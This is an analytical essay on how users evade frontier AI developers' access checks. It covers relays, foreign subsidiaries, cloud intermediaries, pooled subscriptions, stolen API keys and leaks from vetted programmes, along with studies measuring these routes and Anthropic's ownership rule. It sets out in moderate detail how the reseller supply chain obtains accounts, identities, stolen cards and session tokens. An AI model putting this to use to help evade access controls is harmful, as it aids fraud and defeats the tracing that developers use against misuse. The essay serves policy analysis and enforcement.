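# Closing unofficial routes to frontier AI models: enforcement case by case and closure by law

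## The checks on access and the routes around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, all made by American companies. These companies do not sell to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, do not serve customers in China, and in 2026 the US government began to help decide who may use the newest models. A check is any test that a user must pass before getting access, such as a test of location, ownership or identity. A route is a way of reaching a model that avoids one or more checks, and many people who would fail a check use the models this way. To close a route, a developer or a government can act against the people who use or sell it, one at a time, or change the rules for everyone. How well either method works depends a good deal on the route.

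### Hosted access and downloadable weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a trained model's weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Some developers publish their weights for download, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The user sends a request through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets one piece of software call another) and receives an answer. Tech Policy Press points out that a foreign user of a hosted model gains its capability while the weights stay in the United States.

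This arrangement makes withdrawal possible because a host answers each request separately and can refuse the next one. Weights already on someone else's disk can't be withdrawn this way, since whoever holds a copy can run it, duplicate it and pass it on. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

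Although a host can stop future answers, it cannot take back those it has already given. A rival that has collected enough of them can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to build some of the capability into its own model's weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, adds that other Chinese developers can then distill from the rival's model. If a developer closes a route late, some of the damage may already be done.

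### Five kinds of check

The oldest and simplest check is on the customer's region. A developer lists the countries it serves and looks for signs that the customer is in one of them. Anthropic asks for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a study of the Chinese resale market.

Under an ownership rule, a developer refuses to serve a company because of who owns it, wherever the company operates. Anthropic adopted one in September 2025, covering companies whose majority owners are in regions it does not serve. An identity check verifies the individual user. Qian reports that since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when a particular use or a sign of abuse triggers the request. Both are kinds of know-your-customer check, which requires a provider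 to establish who a customer is, and often who owns it, before serving it.

Under vetted access, a developer releases a model or feature only to users it has approved in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. The US government had requested this restriction, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

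Governments require licences for some exports. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers these licences. It can notify a company through an "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for a specified product or customer. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Rozenshtein thinks export control law is the most likely basis for the June order, though lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

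Developers mostly handle vetting and the checks on region, ownership and identity, while the state handles licensing, but this division has become less clear. In the last days of June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to certain "trusted" American organisations while the general restriction still stood. At about that time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

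A user can pass some checks and fail others. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company passes a region check but fails an ownership rule. An American with a valid passport passes an identity check but may still not have been admitted to a vetted programme.

### The reasons for restricting access

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the company cannot easily resist, wherever its offices are and whatever its staff would prefer. On this view, a foreign address offers little protection against military or intelligence use, so checks should test who controls the company. Just Security makes a similar case for government action, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology flows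 to the armed forces.

Misuse in cyberattacks and biology has little to do with nationality. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include cyber operations and biological misuse. These are the developer's own accounts of cases it caught, so they show that people attempt such misuse but not how often. If the worry is what the model can do in anyone's hands, vetting is a much more suitable check than region. The June order shows how hard it can be to agree on the danger. The government acted on a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

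Distillation is the reason American officials cite most often against Chinese companies. Developers routinely use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models, and Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that people largely accept its use by researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. The officials object to distillation through accounts obtained by deception. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies called such campaigns the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported.

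The distillation campaigns are well documented. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. How much the three companies gained is less clear. CNAS, which favours strong action, concedes that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and no outsider has what this requires. It also concedes that Chinese models' test scores, which are strong in software and science and weaker on abstract puzzles, are as consistent with a decision to concentrate on useful skills as they are with distillation.

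Qian says the market mostly serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model, and objects that the White House and Anthropic mistake it for a tool of a few laboratories. But ordinary use can also serve laboratories, because a reseller can store a programmer's requests and the answers, and such records make good training data. Chinese developers say that some resellers sell these records, though Qian could not verify how common this is.

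The remaining reason is tracing. A developer that knows its users can ban an abuser, report a crime or notice that a hundred accounts are acting together. When users go through an intermediary, the developer sees only the intermediary. Qian argues that whatever hides a programmer in Shanghai could equally hide a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. The argument is structural, and no known case supports it. A partial answer from CNAS is that the request still has to reach the model, so the developer can read it and refuse. But the developer no longer knows who asked, so it can't connect one harmless-looking request to the next.

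### Six routes

A relay is a server that forwards many customers' requests to a model through accounts the operator controls. Chinese users call it a "transfer station". The customer pays the operator in yuan, and the developer sees an account that appears to be in a permitted country. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports a count by the security firm Team Cymru. Lenhard (2026) found in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that relays often sell access at a steep discount.

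To a customer, a relay looks like a legitimate aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a service a "shadow API" if it resells a proprietary model in regions that the developer has closed, uses its own credentials in place of the customer's, and does not disclose how it obtains the model. OpenRouter, a large American aggregator, discloses its routing, so it is a documented channel under this definition.

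A company from a closed region can set up a subsidiary in a permitted country, and the subsidiary can openly buy access in its own name. This works with any developer that has no rule about who owns its customers.

Cloud platforms and aggregators can also become routes around the checks, usually unintentionally. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve frontier models to their cloud customers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. The developer's checks then matter only to the extent that Amazon repeats them. An aggregator can present its own credentials to the host. The aggregator holds the information that would identify the end user, and CNAS found that it has no obligation to hand this over. If a customer spreads requests over several hosts, each host sees only part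 of the pattern.

In a pooled subscription, several people share one account, and the developer has checked at most one of them. People share accounts because a flat monthly plan can cost far less than the same usage bought by the unit. Qian describes resellers dividing a single $200 plan among several customers. Another route is to steal an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying customer. A thief who has the key is treated as having passed every check that the customer passed.

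Vetted access programmes can leak. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 approved companies probably had access. His number is a guess, but the weakness he describes is real, because Anthropic approved organisations rather than the individuals who would use the model.

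In practice the routes overlap. A relay may draw on pooled subscriptions, accounts opened in bulk for their free credit, and accounts bought with stolen cards, so two relays with the same prices and customers can have very different legal positions. The entries below refer to US law unless they name another country. The entries on relays and stolen keys follow CNAS, which considers it likely that using fraudulent credentials involves wire fraud and breaches of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against unauthorised computer access.

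| Route | Check it avoids | Who can close it | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Region, ownership, identity | Developers, by closing accounts; companies that host the servers; authorities where the operators live | Breaks the developer's contract and Chinese registration rules; probably a crime if the accounts are fraudulent |
| Subsidiary in a permitted country | Region | Developers, by an ownership rule; legislatures | Allowed, unless the developer has an ownership rule; then it breaks a contract |
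| Cloud platform or aggregator | Any of the developer's checks that the intermediary does not repeat | The intermediary; the developer, through its terms with the intermediary; legislatures | Allowed in itself; breaks a contract if a barred user hides behind it |
| Pooled subscription | Identity, and region for members abroad | Developers | Usually breaks only a contract |
| Stolen key | Every check the key's owner has passed | The owner, by cancelling the key; the host; police and courts | Probably a crime |
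| Leak from a vetted programme | Vetting | The developer; the approved organisations and their suppliers | Breaks a contract; may be a crime, depending on how the user got in |

The table has no row for export licences because any of these routes could be used to evade them. A licence based on nationality requires the host to know its users' nationality, which a relay or a shared account hides. In June, Anthropic could comply only by blocking all users.

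### Case enforcement and closure by rule

Case enforcement means acting under existing rules against identified accounts, operators or companies, one at a time. In December 2024, for example, Microsoft sued the operators of a relay that resold stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Closure by rule means ending a practice for everyone through a statute, a regulation or a general condition of service. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when its ownership rule ended the access that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad still had.

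Enforcing case by case requires finding each offender, and the result binds only that offender. Qian reports that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours of a ban. A rule also binds people nobody has found yet, but it has the most effect on those who were already following the old rule, such as a subsidiary with a legal department and a reputation to protect. A relay operator is already in breach of contract, so another prohibition gives him little new reason to stop. A rule can therefore change the most where the table entry is "allowed". It may still help against relays indirectly, by placing duties on the lawful businesses they rely on, such as cloud hosts and payment firms.

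A rule also depends on case-by-case enforcement, because a developer that bars companies by ownership must still find out who owns its customers. A rule blocks harmless customers along with dangerous ones, which a well-chosen case does not. Both methods can cause displacement, in which users move from a closed route to another route or another model.

Some measures have features of both case-by-case enforcement and closure by law. The June order was case enforcement because it went to a single company under existing regulations, but it had the effect of a general ban for users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

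### What makes a practice entrenched

Relays in China are entrenched because many people use them openly, the authorities tolerate them, and businesses depend on them. Zhang and colleagues traced 17 shadow APIs to 187 academic papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. They could trace the APIs because researchers had left the services' addresses in their published code, which suggests that the researchers saw nothing shameful in using them.

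Beijing tolerates the relays informally. Chinese regulations require AI services to register and undergo a security assessment, and Qian reports that most relays skip this without punishment, although the risk rises as the business grows. Beijing could therefore end the practice without passing a new law, but Qian sees little sign that it wants to.

A relay company called CloseAI advertises to enterprises and, in its own marketing, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. It also lists the cost of bans among its ordinary expenses, which is perhaps more telling than the client list because it means the company already budgets for the usual case-by-case enforcement. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar services (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

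Individual operators are fragile. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time of writing. The trade continues because most participants supply only one part of it, such as accounts, relay servers or retail sales, and the others can quickly replace any that close. By contrast, a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore has a registered name, a bank account and perhaps a product built on Claude, so a new rule can affect it quickly and severely.

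## Measuring how much access avoids the checks

Nobody can judge what a closure achieved without knowing how heavily people used the route beforehand. This baseline measurement must use a method that someone can repeat unchanged later. One reading isn't enough, because use also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise in the days after an American developer releases a new model. Chainalysis could not confirm the cause. Still, a developer that measured use first in a launch week and again in a quiet month might credit its own enforcement with the fall.

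The quantity that matters for distillation is the volume of answers that reach a few heavy buyers, while for tracing it is the number of people behind intermediaries. Researchers have mostly measured what they could see from outside: relay servers, the answers that relays return, advertised prices, and the bills of companies with stolen keys.

These figures leave out some routes. Sales to foreign subsidiaries appear only in a developer's own customer records. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Relay counts also miss people who use a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. According to Qian, Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026. Both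 routes may have contributed, but nobody has published a breakdown.

### Counting relay servers

Team Cymru made the largest count. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, Help Net Security reported in September 2026, and the total later passed 80,000. A longer search finds more servers even in a market that isn't growing, so the two figures don't show that the market grew sevenfold. To measure growth, the firm would have to compare two scans of equal length.

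The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. If the largest provider removed all its relays, about nine-tenths of the total would still be running, even before any operator moved to another provider.

More than 99% of the relays in Team Cymru's scan ran one of two related open-source programs. Lenhard, however, found that almost every relay he examined ran one of two different programs, and Zhang and colleagues found mainly those same two behind 11 of their 17 shadow APIs. The scan may have recognised some programs better than others, or the researchers may have been looking at different businesses. The program that dominates Team Cymru's count can turn subscriptions into API access, which is useful to a wholesaler of accounts, whereas Lenhard looked mostly at shops that sell to the public. Either way, the scan probably missed many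 relays. It would also be an unreliable baseline, because if operators changed their software, a second scan could show a steep fall even though customers noticed no difference.

The count also does not measure the number of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and some servers have no customers. Qian reports that some Chinese developers have built relays for their own use, to keep resellers from getting their work.

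The researchers also looked at the traffic of one cluster of 304 relays, hosted by a few American providers. The cluster was heavily used from China and Hong Kong, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer service. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses there connected to it, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7.

It is much harder to tell from the traffic what they were doing. Seventeen relays sent requests straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but its researchers could not read the prompts or answers and did not claim to have found distillation. Ordinary programming also produces lopsided traffic, because a coding assistant often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets a short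 edit back. A company that wanted training data would want long answers, so the ratio is weak evidence for distillation in particular.

### Testing what relays deliver

A customer who pays a relay may never reach a frontier model. If the relay sells access to GPT-5 but answers with a small open model, it cheats the customer without getting anyone past a check. To find out how often this happens, researchers buy access from relays and compare the answers with those from the official API.

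Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, began their search for services to test with papers accepted in 2024 by two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL. They examined the 2,113 papers that had published code. In 92 of these, the code called a language model through an API, and in 21 it used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. This gave them the 17 services and 187 papers.

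The closest published figure to a rate of use is 21 of 92 projects, or about 23%. But it covers only researchers at two conferences in a single year who released their code. The 187 papers can't give a rate because they were found by searching for the services, which left out everyone who used official access.

Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services in depth. They chose these three because all were popular, were open to the public, and offered every model family in the comparison. Each service sold eight of the tested models, giving 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. The test results cover only these three services, and Zhang and colleagues decline to extend them to the other 14, although Qian writes that the researchers audited 17.

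One of their tests was a fingerprint check, which sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints did not match the model they were labelled as. For another three, the labelled model was the closest match, but the answers still differed substantially from it. The method is fairly reliable. On endpoints that the researchers had built themselves, it wrongly rejected 3% of the correctly labelled ones and missed 5% of those where the model had been swapped.

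A failed match can mean that a service supplied a worse model than advertised, or a better one. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model, so their customers probably did not get past OpenAI's region check. At another, the answers sold as GPT-5-mini looked like those of the full GPT-5, so its customers probably did.

The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. All three shadow endpoints passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the drop as an example of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services gave customers the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money, though they could not confirm this.

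The audit ran from September to December 2025. In a newer test, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. They found unusual answers at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the test does not establish a link between price and honesty. Zhang and colleagues had found that price did not predict accuracy, but neither sample is large enough to settle the matter.

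Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven changed from normal to unusual or back, which a single test would have missed. The test can also miss relays that swap models only some of the time. When the researchers simulated a relay that answered a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the swap in only 4% of runs. They also left out relays without an English interface or card payments, which excludes much of the trade inside China.

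### The supply chain and its prices

Qian describes the relay that a customer sees as the middle layer of a three-layer chain. Upstream, merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide the phone numbers, payment cards and identities the accounts need. Some of the identities belong to real people, whom agents recruit in poorer countries to sit through an in-person check. Downstream are the customers, including smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals. Lenhard adds a layer between the merchants and the relays, the account pool, which combines dozens or hundreds of accounts and sells their capacity to relays. He notes that many operators run both a pool and a relay.

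This structure complicates every count. A single request may pass through a small reseller, a relay and a pool before it reaches the developer, so a scan could find three servers for one customer. But a ban applies to an account in a pool, and that pool may serve many relays.

Qian puts the usual price of Claude at one yuan (about 14 US cents) per dollar of official usage, and gives a range of 70% to 90% below the official price. A Chinese user writing in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* found dozens of sellers on the shopping site Taobao charging a fifth to a tenth of the official price. Lenhard reports larger discounts, with medians between 94.1% and 97.8% at the ten cheapest of the 49 relays he ranked. Because these are only the cheapest relays, their discounts don't contradict Qian's typical price.

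One package that Lenhard cites offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), so the customer paid about 0.13 yuan, or 2 US cents, for each dollar of credit. Lenhard misstates this rate as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic.

An advertised discount can also exaggerate the saving. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and the relay reports how many tokens the customer has used. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The researchers could check the account balance at one of these relays, and found that the customer had paid for the extra tokens. If a relay charges a tenth of the official price per token and adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 1,000, the customer pays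 for 5,200 tokens. That costs as much as 520 tokens at the official price, so the real discount on the input is 48% instead of 90%.

Prices are nevertheless easy to collect repeatedly, and they may help show whether enforcement has worked, since a route that is harder to supply should become more expensive. But demand also affects prices. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports Google's finding that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, while criminals' demand for them was growing.

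### Where the discounts come from

Part of the discount comes from arbitrage, which means buying where a developer charges less and selling where it charges more. Resellers split flat-rate subscriptions, buy other people's unused allowances, and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. This breaks the developer's terms but doesn't require theft, and the method is publicly known.

Reselling free credit is closer to fraud, because a merchant who opens hundreds of accounts under invented names to collect sign-up bonuses meant for new customers is deceiving the company that pays for them. *free tokens for sale*, an analysis by Okta, which sells identity checks, examined Poison Claude, a small English-language seller that describes this business on its own website. The seller pools accounts that hold bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charges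 5% to 15% of the official price.

Other resellers pay with stolen cards or dispute the charge after paying, so the accounts cost them almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of the supply comes from stolen cards, and nobody else has published a figure. A large share would matter for enforcement because banks and police can act against card fraud without new rules about AI.

Model substitution lowers the operator's costs, and the fingerprint results make it the best-tested explanation for the discount. But those results show substitution only at particular endpoints, and they cannot establish how much of the average discount it accounts for.

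The sale of logs, the stored requests and answers, is the least certain explanation because it is unverified. Qian argues that a relay can charge 10% or even 5% of the official price only if it also sells its logs, and several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from these sales. Collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin do circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who calls distillation a multi-billion-yuan industry, but this is very weak evidence. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the warning raised fears of illicit data trading, but the warning does not establish how common that trade is.

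Qian's argument from price isn't convincing on its own. Poison Claude sells at 5% to 15% of the official price and attributes the discount entirely to free credit. It may also sell logs without saying so, but the low price doesn't prove that it does. Outside tests can't detect this either, because a relay can return perfect answers and keep a copy of every one.

### Stolen keys

Theft leaves better records than resale because the victim gets a bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. "LLMjacking" means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives the main figures: some victims were charged more than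 $100,000 in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before the victim cut the thieves off.

Google found that one set of criminals breaks into companies while another runs services called LLM Mixers, which pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One mixer offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable lawful subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied the mixer made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or a little under $2 a call. Google infers from the mixer's price that it could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price is weaker evidence than Google's observation of the stolen keys in use, because relays that use free credit undercut official prices by even more.

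These bills don't measure what the thieves earned. The mixer would need more than 16,000 subscribers paying $60 each to take in $1 million in a month, yet it ran up a bill of almost $1 million for one victim in a working day. The cases don't show how common theft is either, because Mandiant sees only the companies that call it in. Such thefts are probably increasing, though. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, told journalists that his group had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw "a real ecosystem", Infor.pl reported.

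Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* measured the supply of stolen access instead. It analysed a file of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, which someone released on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The file contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let a thief enter without a password. Okta found 561 for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired, and 9,829 for Google. But a Google token can open a person's email as well as an AI model, so most of those thefts may have had nothing to do with AI. A thief could have got in with an unexpired token, but the file doesn't record how many did.

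### Users, servers and tokens

Qian describes a market made up mostly of students, academics and programmers, but she relies on informal conversations and gives no percentages. Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence for one group, since most authors in their set of 187 papers worked at institutions in places such as China where developers restrict access. Lenhard adds start-ups, mid-sized software companies and some larger buyers who want material for distillation. Underground services also have criminal customers. Some users could pass every check but want to pay less, so opening official sales in China would not end the trade.

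Only a few sellers have revealed how many customers they have, all by accident. A configuration error at Poison Claude exposed a page that listed 881 users, 872 of them "active". Because that is 99% of users, "active" probably means that the account was open, not that the person had used it recently. A second seller had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News. Okta thinks Chinese-language sellers are more numerous and much larger.

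Such figures cannot be combined into a useful estimate of the whole market. An address may belong to one student, a whole office or another reseller, a seller may run one server or fifty, and a customer may keep accounts with several relays in case one fails. Team Cymru also did not choose its cluster at random. The cluster had about 13 Chinese and Hong Kong addresses per relay. Multiplying that by 80,000 relays gives roughly one million users, but if each relay had as many users as Poison Claude, the total would be 70 million.

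Token volumes are an even poorer guide to the number of people. In a case that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests to a company's AI models in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). A student might not send that many in years. One distillation campaign like those Anthropic has reported can likewise use more tokens than thousands of hobbyists. A developer could therefore cut unofficial token use sharply by stopping a few large buyers while the number of users barely changed, or ban thousands of small accounts without reducing token use much.

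## Ownership, identity and vetting checks run by developers

A developer can try to keep unwanted customers out before they send any requests. It has to decide whom to exclude, what proof to ask of everyone else, and whether to ask at sign-up or only when an account looks suspicious. The proof it needs depends largely on whom it wants to exclude. For example, a phone number and a billing address are some evidence of where a customer lives, but not of who owns the company that pays the bill.

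### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, Anthropic excluded customers only by region, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could buy access to Claude. On September 4, Anthropic barred organisations controlled through their ownership from a region it does not serve, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described the rule as the first of its kind from a major US AI company and reported that it took effect immediately.

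The rule binds customers through Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which let them use the service only if they comply with the company's policy on supported regions. A Chinese-owned subsidiary that keeps using Claude therefore breaches its contract, though it may not be breaking any law. The rule also covers companies that use Claude through a cloud platform, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted at the time that Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce this with cloud resellers.

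Anthropic put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, and one of its executives accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. The estimate is the nearest thing to a public measure of how heavily subsidiaries had used Claude, since outside researchers cannot count those sales. It is rough because Anthropic made it in advance and neither news report gives the period it covers.

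Within hours, the Chinese developer Zhipu released a toolkit for moving software from Claude to its own GLM-4.5 model, which was priced at a fraction of Claude's rate. Zhipu offered 20 million free tokens and, by its own account, three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier. Alibaba had made a similar offer the year before, when OpenAI restricted access for developers in China. Nobody has reported how many customers took up either offer. A customer's switch to GLM-4.5 counts as a success if Anthropic's aim was to keep Claude's answers away from companies that might distill them, but it is a mixed result if the aim was to slow Chinese AI development, because Zhipu gains the revenue that Anthropic gave up.

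Ten months later, some large Chinese companies were still using Claude. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, based on unnamed sources, into the payments company Ant and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* adds that staff reached these accounts through Ant's intranet. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks. Other companies used Claude on cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure, through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic responded by looking harder for such accounts and shutting them down.

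Ant's arrangement was exactly what the ownership rule prohibited, so Anthropic had either failed to establish who owned the customer or failed to act on that information. ByteDance's arrangement was harder to catch because each engineer looked like a private individual, with no owner to check. The practices reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law, which left Anthropic to enforce its rule alone.

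### Working out indirect ownership

The phrase "directly or indirectly" matters when one company holds a stake in another through a third. Suppose firm A, headquartered in China, owns 60% of firm B in Singapore, and B owns 70% of firm C, also in Singapore. C wants to buy access to Claude.

One method multiplies the shares along the chain:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

Under this method, A indirectly owns 42% of C, which is below the threshold. The figure measures A's economic interest, because A would receive 42% of C's profits if C paid them all out and B passed on its share.

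The other method traces control one step at a time. A owns a majority of B, so it can normally choose B's directors. B owns a majority of C, so B's directors can choose C's. A can therefore decide what C does, and the method treats C as majority-owned from China.

Anthropic's wording bars C because A controls it, even though the multiplied share is only 42%. The 50% sentence could support either method on its own, but it begins "This includes", so it illustrates the broader prohibition in the sentence before, which concerns control. The reason for the rule also supports this reading. Anthropic worries that Chinese law can compel a parent company, which can then give orders to its subsidiaries, and the 42% figure does not measure A's power to give orders to C.

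The control reading can reach a long way. In a chain of four companies, each holding 51% of the next, the firm at the top controls the one at the bottom with an economic interest of about 13% (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). Multiplication sometimes catches a company that the step-by-step method misses. If A owns 40% of C directly and also owns 30% of B, which owns another 40% of C, then A's total interest is 0.40 + (0.30 × 0.40), or 52%, although A has a majority of neither company. The 50% sentence plausibly covers this case on its own terms. A company that wants to be sure it complies should therefore apply both methods. It should also look beyond companies, because the 50% sentence mentions only corporate owners. A Singapore start-up owned by several people in China would fall under the rule, if at all, through the vaguer test of control. (Government ownership rules have thresholds of their own.)

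For this calculation, Anthropic must know both shareholdings and where A has its headquarters. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists what an organisation must supply when Anthropic decides to verify it: a legal name, an address, a business registration number, and a photo ID for the person completing the check. The list doesn't include the organisation's owners. C's registration number may lead to a public register that names B as its shareholder, but A's stake in B would be in a different entry, perhaps in another country's register.

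The Atlantic Council recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their beneficial owners, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls them. Its evidence comes from the spyware trade, where companies have repeatedly set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. The comparison is imperfect, since spyware vendors were avoiding limits on selling rather than buying, but in both trades a company can change its structure faster than anyone can update a list of named companies.

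### OpenAI and Google in Singapore and Hong Kong

Developers could avoid questions of ownership by refusing everyone in a city where Chinese companies have subsidiaries, but they would lose a good deal by doing so in Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both opened applied AI laboratories there within a year, while Anthropic advertised local jobs and Tencent increased its investment.

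In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both developers confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts what the Defense Department may buy and does not prohibit American companies from selling AI to a listed firm's subsidiaries.

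OpenAI replied that it does not allow access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, provided it can apply its protections there and monitor for abuse. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper a customer's nationality alone should not decide whether it gets access. The Korean journalist 최 reported in *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매* that OpenAI also gave a political reason, saying it wants AI shaped by democratic values to spread more widely than the AI of authoritarian governments.

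Google replied that it offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. It conceded that limits on where it sells cannot prevent distillation by themselves. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* suggests that OpenAI also sells in Hong Kong, but the Atlantic Council lists it among the places where OpenAI restricts access.

| Developer | Serves Hong Kong | Serves Chinese-owned companies in Singapore | Main safeguard |
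|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Exclusion by ownership |
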